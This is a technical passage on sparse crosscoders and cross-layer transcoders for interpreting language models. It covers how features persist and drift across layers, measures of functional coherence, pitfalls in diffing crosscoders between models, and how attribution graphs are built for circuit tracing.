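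A decoder norm near zero is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent from a layer. Minder and colleagues checked such cases by finding the scale at which a latent's direction in the chat model best fit the base model's vectors. A similar check across layers would have to fit a new direction as well as a scale, because the direction may have changed.

### Which layers a latent can read and rebuild

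The version above is *acausal*, because every latent reads from all the layers and rebuilds all of them, including layers earlier than some of those it reads. Lindsey and colleagues also describe two causal forms:

| Form | Reads | Rebuilds | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All layers | All layers | Describing which features the layers have in common |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones | Following a feature forward from where it appears |
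| Strictly causal | The residual stream at one layer | Only outputs that the model computes from that point on | Explaining how the MLPs compute new features |

An acausal latent is poor evidence about causes. Suppose the model first detects at layer 12 that a sentence is sarcastic. A latent that reads this from layer 12 may also have a decoder direction at layer 3, because sarcastic sentences tend to contain exaggerated adjectives that layer 3 already represents. The latent would then seem to be active at layer 3, even though the model has not yet detected sarcasm there.

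The causal forms rule this out, because if a latent reads only layer 3, its strength cannot depend on anything the model computes later. They also allow shortcuts in circuit tracing. If a latent that reads layer 10 responds to what a latent from layer 1 contributes there, researchers can link the two directly and skip the copies in between.

A weakly causal latent still reconstructs the residual stream at the layer it reads, so it may describe information without explaining how the model computed it. Lindsey and colleagues also tried a strictly causal form, the cross-layer transcoder, which predicts only MLP outputs. It cannot capture what attention layers compute, so they propose treating attention as a fixed linear step or giving it a separate dictionary. They found that both causal forms help simplify circuits, but they consider how to validate the results an open question.

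### Features that persist and features that form across layers

Lindsey and colleagues had two reasons to expect some features to belong to several layers. One is that features can persist from layer to layer. In their hypothetical circuit, 13 latents represent just three features. Features 1 and 2 are in the residual stream from layer L to layer L+4, which accounts for ten of the latents. The MLPs at layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into feature 3, which is present from layer L+2 to layer L+4 and accounts for the other three. Of the 14 arrows between latents, ten connect a feature to itself, and four show features 1 and 2 producing feature 3 at each of the two MLPs. An ideal crosscoder would represent this circuit with three latents and two arrows.

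The other reason is *cross-layer superposition*. In ordinary superposition, a feature is spread over several neurons in one layer, and the same could happen across layers. The MLP at layer 6 receives the output of layer 5 as part of its input, but for many computations that output makes little difference, so the two MLPs work roughly in parallel on the same input. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, two layers can share one step. Layer 5 might supply 60% of a feature for legal contracts and layer 6 the other 40%. Separate dictionaries for the two MLP outputs would then each contain a partial feature that fires on the same text, while a dictionary trained on both outputs could represent them as one feature.

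Shi and colleagues point out that a feature can persist across layers without those layers having formed it jointly. If layer 5 writes a feature in full and no later layer changes it, the feature will be present at many layers, but only layer 5 formed it. A crosscoder latent with large decoder norms at many layers could represent either a feature like this or one that several layers formed together.

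### One crosscoder against 18 SAEs

To test whether real models have this structure, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They used the same penalty weight for both methods. For each compute budget, they searched for the best number of latents and training steps.

With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than separate SAEs for each layer. This suggests that the layers contain a lot of redundant information, which the SAEs encode repeatedly. But each crosscoder latent has an encoder and a decoder direction for all 18 layers, so training it takes as much compute as training 18 SAE latents. With equal compute, the SAEs did better, and in large training runs the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss.

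The crosscoder's clearest advantage was that it described the whole model with far fewer active latents than the 18 SAEs together needed for the same reconstruction error. Part of this difference comes from how latents are counted, since a feature that persists through ten layers counts as ten active latents in the SAEs but one in the crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that grouping SAE latents that fire together could in theory achieve the same reduction. They expect this to be difficult in practice because SAE training is partly random, and the imperfect matches between SAEs trained with different seeds support that expectation.

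Demou and colleagues found that crosscoders did worse than SAEs on four open models. In Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder explained 78% of the variance and the SAE baseline explained 87%. In GPT-2 Small, the figures were 87% and 93%. These results are compatible with those of Lindsey and colleagues. Each dictionary had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, but the crosscoder's latents had to represent eight layers and an SAE's only one.

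Reconstruction can also be much worse at some depths than at others. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports an acausal crosscoder trained at 17 places in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. The study scores reconstructions by how well the model predicts text when they replace its own activations. A score of 1 means predictions are as good as the original model's, and 0 means they are no better than after setting the layer's MLP activations to zero. The score fell from above 0.9 at the first layer to 0.13 at the last. This crosscoder was very small, with only 1,536 latents for all 17 places, and a larger one would probably do better. Still, the average score across layers can be good even when the dictionary barely describes one of them.

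Lindsey and colleagues hoped to save compute with a windowed crosscoder, in which each latent reads from and reconstructs only K neighbouring layers. Setting K to 1 gives separate SAEs, and setting it to 18 gives the full crosscoder. Between these extremes, the loss changed roughly in proportion to K, and no window size gave an especially good trade-off between loss and compute. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same compute. The steady change in loss suggests that features vary widely in how many layers they span. If most had spanned, say, four layers, windows much wider than four should have brought little further gain.

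The weakly causal version was slightly more compute-efficient than the full crosscoder and slightly less efficient than the SAEs. It needed three to four times as many latents to match the full crosscoder's performance. This may be because each latent reads only one layer and cannot combine evidence from several, so a feature that two layers build together may need two latents. Lindsey and colleagues used a fairly simple implementation and think that, with faster code for the decoders, this version might reach the same loss with less compute than SAEs.

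### How a feature's strength changes with depth

Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen latents, scaling each latent's norms to a maximum of 1. Most latents peaked at one layer and were weaker before and after it. Some fell off abruptly, but many declined gradually and had substantial norms at most or even all layers.

Cross-layer superposition would produce gradual growth, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that one layer could also write the whole feature and the next could amplify it. Rescaling each layer might contribute to the gradual decline after the peak, because it shrinks a contribution of fixed length as the residual stream's vectors grow.

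A gradual curve can also be an average of abrupt changes. Suppose a feature appears suddenly at layer 2 on half of its tokens and at layer 6 on the other half. A crosscoder latent has one strength per token, shared across all layers, so it cannot be on at layer 4 for the first group and off at that layer for the second. If a single latent covers both groups, the decoder that minimises the squared error has half its full norm at layers 2 to 5 and its full norm from layer 6 onwards. With many different starting layers, the curve would rise smoothly even though the feature appears abruptly on every token. This is a serious possibility because Lawson and colleagues found that their latents were active at different layers on different tokens.

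Lindsey and colleagues also trained one crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of different sizes. Each latent had 30 decoder norms, one per layer, and the researchers looked for groups of norms that tend to be large together. When they asked for four groups, one covered the early layers of all three models and another covered the later layers. The middle layers of the smallest model formed a third group, and those of the two larger models formed a fourth. Features therefore seem more likely to extend across layers within the early, middle or late part of a model than from one part to another. This is only rough evidence, because the method always returns the number of groups requested, and features that fade gradually would tend to produce blocks of neighbouring layers anyway.

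### How far directions drift

Because each layer has its own decoder, one can measure a latent's *direction drift* by comparing its decoder directions at different layers. Lindsey and colleagues found that most latents' directions were much more similar across layers than chance would produce, but still changed substantially, even between layers where the decoder norm stayed large. Latents varied widely. One kept a fairly stable direction wherever its norm was large, while another changed direction rapidly even though its norm stayed large throughout the model.

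Being more stable than chance is a weak standard. In a 1,000-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, so a pair with a cosine of only 0.3 would easily meet it.

Studies without crosscoders have found similar drift. Henry compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the layers where the concept takes shape, and found a cosine below 0.5 in 91.5% of 493 combinations of concept and model, and below 0.1 in 15.4%. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), most steering directions also changed greatly with depth. The exception was a direction for a risk-taking persona, which kept a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.5 with itself over 14 to 16 layers. However, pairs of directions that were similar at one layer were also similar at other layers, which suggests that related directions rotate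 together. If all features did so, a single rotation per layer would explain the drift, and latents would not need separate decoder directions. That is unlikely because crosscoder latents drift at very different rates.

Directions seem more stable across nearby layers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found that an SAE latent at layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B had counterparts at neighbouring layers with very similar decoder directions. Adding the layer-28 direction to the residual stream at earlier layers steered the model about as strongly as adding it at layer 28. This shows that the added vector passes through the layers in between, but not that the model itself represents the feature along that direction at the earlier layers.

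Some of the drift in a crosscoder may come from additions to a feature rather than changes to the original. If an MLP responds to a feature along u by adding an equally long vector at right angles to it, the latent's best decoder direction turns by 45 degrees, but a probe along u still works perfectly. Decoder directions alone therefore cannot distinguish features that persist unchanged from those that later computation modifies, although Barez and colleagues write that crosscoders do so. That also requires testing whether the old direction still carries the feature at the new layer.

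### What an MLP does to a feature

Lindsey and colleagues looked for the source of the drift by training a crosscoder on both sides of a single MLP. Its encoder reads only the stream before the MLP, and its decoders rebuild both that stream and the MLP's output. A latent with a large decoder norm only on the input side represents information that the MLP does not write back. A large norm only on the output side suggests that the MLP computed a new feature, and large norms on both sides suggest that it passed on an existing one.

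The latents fell into three clear groups along these lines. One can estimate what produced each new feature from its virtual weights with the latents already in the stream, weighted by those latents' strengths. The new features were often more abstract than their inputs. For example, one fired on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were latents for individual words of this kind in particular contexts.

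For the latents with similar norms on both sides, the researchers compared the two decoder directions. On average these were weakly positively related, but this varied widely between latents. MLPs therefore seem to relay many features in a different direction without changing when they fire. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this explains the drift from layer to layer.

Relaying a feature this way can change its direction a lot without erasing the original vector. If each MLP adds a copy that is half as long as the feature's current vector and at right angles to all the earlier ones, the cosine between the feature's vector and its original direction falls to 0.33 after ten layers.

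Droste and colleagues provide some causal evidence that MLPs respond to existing features. They removed a latent from the residual stream in Pythia-160M and measured the effect on a latent in the next MLP's output. In 91.9% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, the MLP latent changed by at least two of its standard deviations. These pairs were the most likely to show an effect. The experiment also does not distinguish MLPs that relay a feature from MLPs that use it to compute a different one.

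There are also reasons to be cautious about the three groups. The crosscoder used the summed penalty, which can push a small decoder norm to zero, so some latents that appear on only one side of the MLP may belong to both. Minder and colleagues concluded that the similar three-way split in their own crosscoder was largely an artefact of the loss. A 2025 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reproduced three groups, and a range of cosines among shared features, in artificial data for two models, built from known shared and exclusive features. Because such a simple setup can produce both patterns, finding them around an MLP is weak evidence about the mechanism behind them.

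### Why a shared activation does not show a shared role

A crosscoder cannot test whether a feature is active on the same inputs at different layers, because its design already assumes this. If a feature is active at layer 3 but not at layer 9 on some tokens, and at both on others, the crosscoder can represent it only with several latents or with some error. Demou and colleagues note that the loss scores each layer's reconstruction separately, so training doesn't favor latents that represent the same feature at different layers, and two features that always occur together can share a latent.

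A feature can fire on the same tokens across layers and still change its role. At layer 5, attention heads might use a "this text is in French" feature to determine which earlier words they attend to, while at layer 25 the MLPs might use it to make French words more likely in the prediction. A single latent would describe both uses, and its decoder directions show where the feature is written but not which components read it.

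Lindsey and colleagues found a similar problem when they used a crosscoder with a million latents to compare the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model. Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned decoder directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. They suspect that the finetuned model uses an existing concept in a new way for these latents, but they did not investigate this in depth.

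The effect test could reveal such changes of role, but it requires care with a crosscoder. The strengths in an acausal crosscoder depend on all the layers, so the whole model has to be run once to compute them and again with the feature removed. Subtracting the latent's contribution at every layer can also remove too much. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and keeps the same direction, with a decoder norm of 1, through four layers. Subtracting it at the first layer also removes it from the other three unless a later layer writes it again, so subtracting it at all four leaves it at −3 by the last.

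A latent's effect also depends on which others are active. In the unmodified crosscoder on the small story-writing model, the strongest latent at an MLP neuron accounted for only 30% of the total size of all the latents' contributions, on average. When the researchers kept only the strongest latent at each neuron in the second layer, the reconstruction preserved just 10% of the performance it had with all the latents. Adding a penalty on the other latents' contributions during training raised this to 63%. In an ordinary crosscoder, then, most of a latent's effect through an MLP depends on the other active latents, which can change from layer to layer even when the latent's own activation does not.

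## Checking that a crosscoder feature depends on more than one layer

Researchers often use the lengths of a crosscoder feature's decoder directions to judge how many layers the feature spans, but its activation may depend on far fewer layers. In May 2026, Demou and colleagues measured this difference with crosscoders trained on eight neighbouring layers from the middle of each of four models.

### Two measures of coherence

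*Norm coherence* is the sum of a latent's decoder norms divided by the largest of them:

norm coherence = Σₗ ‖d(l)‖ / maxₗ ‖d(l)‖

It is 1 if the latent writes to a single layer, and equals the number of layers if all the norms are the same. *Functional coherence* has the same form but replaces each norm with a sensitivity S(l):

S(l) = average of |f − f₋ₗ| / (f + ε)

functional coherence = Σₗ S(l) / maxₗ S(l)

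Here f is the latent's normal strength on a token, and f₋ₗ is its strength after the researchers set layer l's vector to zero in the crosscoder's input. They leave the other layers' vectors and the language model unchanged. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

Suppose a latent covers four layers with decoder norms of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Its norm coherence is 3.4/1 = 3.4, so it seems to belong to almost all four. But if its sensitivities are 0.9, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, its functional coherence is only 1.1/0.9, or about 1.2, because most of its activation comes from the first layer.

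In Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 out of a possible 8, while functional coherence averaged about 2. A functional coherence of 2 can come from two equally important layers or from uneven sensitivities across more layers, such as 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, with zero at the other three.

The ratio doesn't measure how large the sensitivities are. A latent that loses 10% of its strength when any one layer is missing scores 8, and so does one that loses 90%. The first has redundant inputs and can work without any single layer, while the second needs all the layers at once.

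Tokens on which a latent is normally silent can also distort the score. Demou and colleagues define the average over all tokens, use 10 million of them, and set ε to 10⁻⁸. If zeroing a layer makes the latent fire at strength 0.5 on one normally silent token, that token adds 50 million to the sum and raises the average by 5, whereas a token on which the latent switches off adds at most 1 to the sum. Averaging only over tokens on which the latent normally fires is safer.

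### Two proposed causes and two remedies

Demou and colleagues blame two properties of the standard crosscoder. Each layer has its own encoder and decoder, with nothing to link a latent's directions at different layers, and the loss does not penalise a latent for depending on a single layer.

The sparsity rule probably contributes to the high norm coherence. These crosscoders use BatchTopK, which doesn't penalize a latent for writing to an extra layer, and doing so reduces the error whenever the latent's activation is even slightly correlated with that layer's vectors.

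The first remedy is *tensor factorisation*. The encoder weights form a three-dimensional table, with one entry for each combination of coordinate j, latent i and layer l. In the simpler of two versions, each entry is

E(j, i, l) = Σᵣ W(j, r) U(i, r) V(l, r)

Each r is a pattern that all the latents share. W gives the pattern's direction, V gives its strength at each layer, and U gives its weight in each latent. A training step that changes a pattern therefore changes many latents at several layers together. The main experiments use a more flexible version, the tensor ring, in which the same layer pattern can act differently for different latents. The decoder has a separate factorisation of the same kind.

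At the sizes in the main experiments, factorisation hardly limits which weights are possible. The factorised dictionaries have about as many parameters as the standard ones. For GPT-2 Small, the simpler version has 5,866 patterns, and 6,144 would be enough to reproduce any weight table of that shape exactly. So any benefit of factorisation probably comes mainly from how the weights change together during training.

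The second remedy is *stochastic layer masking*. During training, each layer's vector has a 5% chance of being set to zero in the encoder's input, independently for each token. About a third of tokens lose at least one layer, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight original vectors. If a latent reads only layer 12, it does not activate when layer 12 is missing, and the reconstruction gets worse at every layer where the latent would have helped.

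Neither masking nor factorisation raised functional coherence on its own in Pythia-410M, but together they roughly doubled it. Demou and colleagues suggest that masking pushes latents to use more layers, while factorisation makes it easier for a latent to extend to layers it doesn't yet use. Without masking, reducing the number of parameters to an eighth left coherence between 1.5 and 2.1, so a tighter factorisation does not spread latents over more layers by itself.

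The doubling is weaker evidence than it seems, because masking trains the latents to handle the same disturbance that functional coherence measures. The correspondence scores had the same weakness, so Kaneko and colleagues relied mainly on interventions for independent evidence.

### Better probes without more coherence

Without masking, factorisation reduced the crosscoder's squared error by about 30–50%, depending on the model. In Gemma 2 2B, it raised the share of variance explained to 86%, almost level with the SAE, although the squared error was still 28% above the SAE's. Adding masking made reconstruction only slightly worse.

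Demou and colleagues also tested how well single latents could classify text. For each of six tasks, they chose the latent that best separated the classes on training examples and calculated its F1 score on new ones. The table gives the averages in percent.

| Model | SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
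| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The factorised crosscoder without masking had the best probing F1 on every model, but in Pythia-410M, the only model with published coherence averages, it was no more coherent than the standard crosscoder. Raising the masking rate in that model from 0 to 10% increased functional coherence from about 2 to 4 and lowered F1 by up to 14 points. A latent can therefore be useful for probing without depending on many layers. The paper's headline gains also come from different variants. The variant without masking raises F1 by roughly 10 to 30 points over the standard crosscoder, but doubling coherence requires masking, which reduces the F1 gain to 6 to 24 points.

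On GPT-2 Small, the standard crosscoder did slightly better overall than the SAE, mostly because of one task based on EuroParl, a collection of European Parliament texts in many languages. It scored 85.0 on that task and the SAE scored 67.4, but the SAE did better on four of the other five. Demou and colleagues trained each dictionary only once, so a difference of two points may be due to chance, though chance is much less likely to explain the gaps of 20 or 30 points. Kaneko and colleagues set a stricter standard for such comparisons by training every method with the same five random seeds and correcting their significance tests for the 56 comparisons they made on each measure.

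### Semantic and surface latents

Demou and colleagues found that the latents with the highest functional coherence often represent concepts. In a masked, factorised crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, a latent for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, and one for verbs of advocacy, such as "lobbying" and "pleaded", had 7.1. Latents for digits and closing brackets scored 1.0. All these latents had norm coherences between 5.5 and 7.4, so decoder norms alone would not have separated the two groups.

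GPT-4o-mini then rated each latent's strongest examples on two scales, one for shared meaning and one for surface patterns such as punctuation or grammatical form. A latent counted as semantic if it scored above 0.7 for meaning and below 0.3 for surface patterns, and as a surface latent if the reverse was true. Many of the 16,384 latents in each dictionary fell into neither group.

| Model | Standard: semantic | Standard: surface | Factorised and masked: semantic | Factorised and masked: surface |
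|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 160 | 2,948 | 2,045 | 5,934 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 3,184 | 1,324 | 9,074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 8,693 | 1,195 | 8,925 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 405 | 6,624 | 3,319 | 4,153 |

The number of semantic latents rose by a factor of 3 to 13, but this comparison does not show that greater coherence caused the rise, because the judge did not rate the factorised crosscoder without masking. That version was better at probing, so factorisation alone might account for much of the gain. The number of surface latents also rose in three of the four models, so the new dictionaries have more latents with a clear pattern of either kind.

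The judge is another source of error. Demou and colleagues acknowledge that inexpensive models are not always reliable at this distinction, especially when words share both a grammatical role and a meaning. A more direct test of the link between coherence and meaning would compare the judge's ratings of high- and low-coherence latents across a single dictionary, matched for how often they fire.

### What low coherence says about the model

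Demou and colleagues describe the low scores as a failure to learn cross-layer features. That may be true of the dictionary, but a latent can read from one layer even when the model carries the feature through many. If the model writes a feature at layer 9 and carries it unchanged to layer 16, the encoder can read it from any one of those layers. It gains little by reading several, because neighbouring layers share most of their content and other features interfere in much the same way at each. If the interference were independent at each layer, reading several would help by partly averaging it out.

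The weakly causal crosscoders that Lindsey and colleagues tried are the clearest case. Each latent reads from only one layer by design, so its functional coherence must be 1, even if it helps reconstruct the activations at every later layer. The digit latents may be similar. The model can recognise a digit from the token itself, and that information probably stays in the residual stream for many layers, so a latent that reads it from just one layer could represent one of the model's most persistent features.

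High functional coherence does not establish that the model has one persistent feature either. When layer 12 is missing, masked training rewards the crosscoder for using any information at the other layers that predicts what layer 12 contained. For example, a latent for American cities might detect "place name" at an early layer and "city in the United States" at a later one. The latent would depend on both layers, even though the model represents something different at each.

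To check which of the model's layers contain the information, one can train a separate probe at each layer to predict from that layer's vector alone when the latent fires. If every probe works well, the information is present at every layer, regardless of which layer the crosscoder reads. If only the layer-12 probe works, the latent's low coherence probably reflects a real difference between the layers. Probes cannot show whether the model uses the information at each layer. Testing that requires removing the information there and measuring the effect.

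The choice of layers may affect the scores too. All eight layers were consecutive and came from the middle of the model, where Lad and colleagues found that deleting or swapping layers does little harm. A crosscoder that includes the first and last layers might have lower norm coherence, and its latents might need to combine more layers.

### The problem with zeroing a layer

Setting a layer's vector to zero gives the crosscoder an input that normal text never produces. It also removes the part that all token vectors share, along with the information about the particular token.

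Suppose layer A adds 1 to a latent's input when the feature is present and 0 otherwise, while layer B adds 3 on every token. If the bias is −3, the latent's strength is 1 when the feature is present. Zeroing either layer's vector switches the latent off, so both sensitivities are 1 and the functional coherence is 2. But layer B carries no information about the feature. Replacing layer B's vector with its average over many tokens leaves the latent's strength unchanged, so layer B's sensitivity is 0 by this measure. For a rare feature, replacing layer A's vector with its average still removes nearly all of the latent's strength, so the coherence falls to about 1.

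Researchers who remove components from language models have the same problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with averages instead. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), replacing an activation with its average, or with its value on another input, keeps the model closer to its usual activations than setting it to zero does. Both replacements remove only the information that varies between inputs.

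*The Hydra Effect* (2023) favours replacing activations with values from other inputs, because those values really occur. It also points out that zeros are usually unfamiliar to a network unless its training included randomly dropping layers. Zeroing a layer therefore makes the comparison between masked and unmasked crosscoders uneven, because only the masked ones have learned to handle a missing layer. Replacing a layer's vector with that layer's vector from another token would be unfamiliar to both, because the eight vectors would no longer describe the same token.

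A latent's threshold can also distort its sensitivities, whatever replacement we use. Suppose a latent fires only when its input exceeds 0.95, and layer A contributes 0.9 and layer B 0.1. Removing either contribution turns the latent off, so its functional coherence is 2, even though 90% of its input comes from one layer. Gradually reducing each layer's contribution would reveal this imbalance.

### Warnings from crosscoders that compare two models

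Crosscoders that compare two models have produced several similar errors. Researchers usually classify a latent as shared if its decoder norms for the two models are similar, and as exclusive to one model if its norm for the other is near zero. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) still assigns features to models by each model's share of the decoder norm, though it uses BatchTopK to avoid errors caused by the older sparsity penalty.

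Minder and colleagues compared Gemma's base and chat versions and described two problems: **complete shrinkage**, in which a weak feature loses its decoder direction, and **latent decoupling**, in which separate latents represent a shared feature. Shrinkage leaves the feature in the base model's reconstruction error, so they told the two apart by measuring how well the latent's direction explained that error and how well it explained the reconstruction itself. In a crosscoder trained across layers, shrinkage could make a feature seem to start later than it does, and decoupling could make one feature look like two, one early and one late.

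In a crosscoder trained on a base model and a chat model, 109 pairs of latents had decoder directions with a cosine above 0.9, even though one latent in each pair was assigned only to the chat model and the other only to the base model. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, and in others their contexts overlapped substantially. Some pairs therefore look like one feature split in two, while others may reflect a concept that both models represent in the same way but use on different text. Lawson and colleagues observed that their latents were active at different layers on different tokens. If the same is true of a feature in a crosscoder across layers, it could produce similar pairs.

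Whether decoder norms are informative depends on how researchers train the crosscoder. Minder and colleagues added the contributions of supposedly chat-specific latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own output. In a crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, the half of these latents with the most one-sided norms closed 50% of the gap on the first few tokens of a response, while the other half closed 6%. In one trained with the summed penalty, ranking latents by norm did not identify the more important ones.

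Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* why a small dictionary favours shared latents even with the summed penalty. A latent that is equally useful in two models incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in both, so its net benefit is doubled. By the same reasoning, a latent that is equally useful at eight layers has eight times the net benefit of one useful at a single layer. When the dictionary is too small for all the features, single-layer latents may be left out.

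The exclusive latents that remain can be harder to interpret. In the real models that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. They reproduced the difference in artificial data using 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but it disappeared with 4,096 latents for 450 features. A latent that seems exclusive to one layer and fires on unrelated kinds of text may therefore be a sign that the dictionary is too small.

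Rare features are at a similar disadvantage. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that standard crosscoders miss small changes from narrow fine-tuning because representing frequent shared features reduces reconstruction error more than representing those changes. They added a loss term for the difference between the original and fine-tuned models, selected a few latents by decoder norm, and tested each one by steering. A crosscoder trained across layers might also miss a small change that one layer makes to a feature, even if later layers rely on that change.

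Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested whether latents were exclusive to one model using a method that does not rely on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's decoder direction. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction, and a language model judged how similar the effects were. Many latents that looked nearly exclusive in a standard crosscoder, judging by their norms, had almost identical effects in both models. Reserving some latents for each model gave better results on this test but produced more false positives in artificial data.

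Similar decoder norms can also make a feature look shared between two models when it may not be. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared an ordinary small transformer with one that sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Many latents had similar norms in both models, although their decoder directions were nearly at right angles. They conclude that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. However, they trained the two models independently, so there was no reason for a shared feature to have the same direction in both. Neither the norms nor the angles show whether these features are shared.

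### A checklist for cross-layer features

Before accepting a crosscoder latent as one feature that spans several layers, researchers can make these checks:

1. **Repeat the training.** Use several seeds and see whether a latent with similar examples and a similar spread over layers appears each time.
2. **Measure what the latent reads.** Replace each layer's vector with its average and with vectors from other tokens. Use tokens on which the latent fires, and report the separate sensitivities as well as the coherence score.
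3. **Look for the feature at each layer.** Train a probe on each layer alone, including layers where the decoder norm is near zero, and test it on new text.
4. **Search for split features.** Look for other latents with similar directions or examples that cover the remaining layers or contexts.
5. **Check the meaning.** Read the examples that each layer's probe ranks highest, since a broad early feature and a narrower late one can share a latent.
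6. **Test the effect in the model.** Remove the feature at one layer at a time, and compare the result with removing other active latents of similar strength.

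## Tracing computation with cross-layer transcoders

Circuit tracing is the strongest practical reason to treat a feature that appears at several layers as one feature, because each duplicate adds a node to the graph and lengthens the paths through it. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a strictly causal variant of the crosscoder, merges these duplicates during training. But it can also merge steps that the model performs separately, which leaves part of the computation out of the graph.

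### What merging gains and what it can hide

Because the residual stream grows with depth, it can be useful for a model to amplify a feature at many layers instead of writing it once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give an example from the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". They first traced it with *per-layer transcoders*, separate dictionaries that each predict one MLP's output from its input. The resulting graph contained a path of length 7 consisting only of Copenhagen latents. A cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with latents at layer 1.

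The shorter graph is easier to read and less fragile. If one dictionary in a chain of seven lacks a Copenhagen latent, the trace breaks there, and nobody can follow it back to the prompt.

In the per-layer graph for the same prompt, the Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph contains no such loop. If the loop exists in the model, the CLT graph has the right features but misrepresents how they interact.

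### The equations and the replacement model

Let h(k) be the residual stream that the MLP at layer k reads, and y(l) the output of the MLP at layer l. Latent i at layer k has strength

fᵢ(k) = JumpReLU(eᵢ(k) · h(k))

JumpReLU sets any response below a learned threshold to zero, as in the Gemma 2 SAEs. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for its own layer and for every later one, so the predicted MLP output is

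ŷ(l) = Σₖ Σᵢ fᵢ(k) dᵢ(k→l), with k running from the first layer to l

A per-layer transcoder is the special case in which a latent writes only to its own layer. Training minimises

Σₗ ‖y(l) − ŷ(l)‖² + λ Σₖ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖Dᵢ(k)‖ fᵢ(k))

where Dᵢ(k) is all of the latent's decoder directions joined into one long vector, and c is a constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty is roughly a count of the active latents.

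Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

A *replacement model* uses the CLT's predictions in place of every MLP output. Attention runs as usual, but errors at early layers change the input to all later layers. The best replacement for the 18-layer model had the same top prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with a probability below 80%, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. However, Barez and colleagues point out that the prompts were short and resembled the CLT's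 training data, and that the model was small.

A replacement model whose output differs from the original model's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* that keeps the attention patterns and normalisation factors the original model computed on that prompt. They also add the reconstruction error, y(l) − ŷ(l), to each MLP output at each token. With both changes, the local model reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly.

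This agreement is not evidence that the CLT is right, because the error terms would produce the same agreement even if the dictionary had no latents. The local replacement model provides evidence about the CLT only when someone changes one of its latents and checks whether the original model responds in the same way.

### The attribution graph

With attention and normalisation frozen, the effect of one active latent on another latent's response is linear, so it can be written as a single number. The *attribution graph* has a node for each active latent at each token, each token of the prompt, each error term and each candidate output. The edge from a source latent s to a target latent t is

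A(s→t) = fₛ Σₗ dₛ(l) · J(l→t) eₜ

The sum runs over the layers that s writes to before t reads the stream. J(l→t) accounts for all the routes from layer l to t, through the stream itself and through the frozen attention heads. Suppose s has strength 2 and writes at layers 3 and 4, contributing 0.3 and 0.2 to t's response per unit of strength. The edge is then 2 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 1. If the other latents contribute 0.5, the prompt tokens 0.1 and the error terms 0.4, t's response before its threshold is exactly 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 2.

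One edge can combine writes at many layers. This makes the graph compact but hides which layers contributed to it. Ameisen and colleagues simplify the graph further by pruning, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

Error terms have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one stops there. For a scrambled request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not find what triggered the model's refusal.

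Freezing attention also hides a feature's effect on where attention heads attend. If a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show why the heads attended to that token. A feature that persists because heads use it in this way can therefore seem to do nothing at those layers. A later extension by OpenMOSS adds interpretable attention units to the graph and traces what determines their attention. Neuronpedia now supports this extension for Qwen3-1.7B.

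### How the two kinds of transcoder compare

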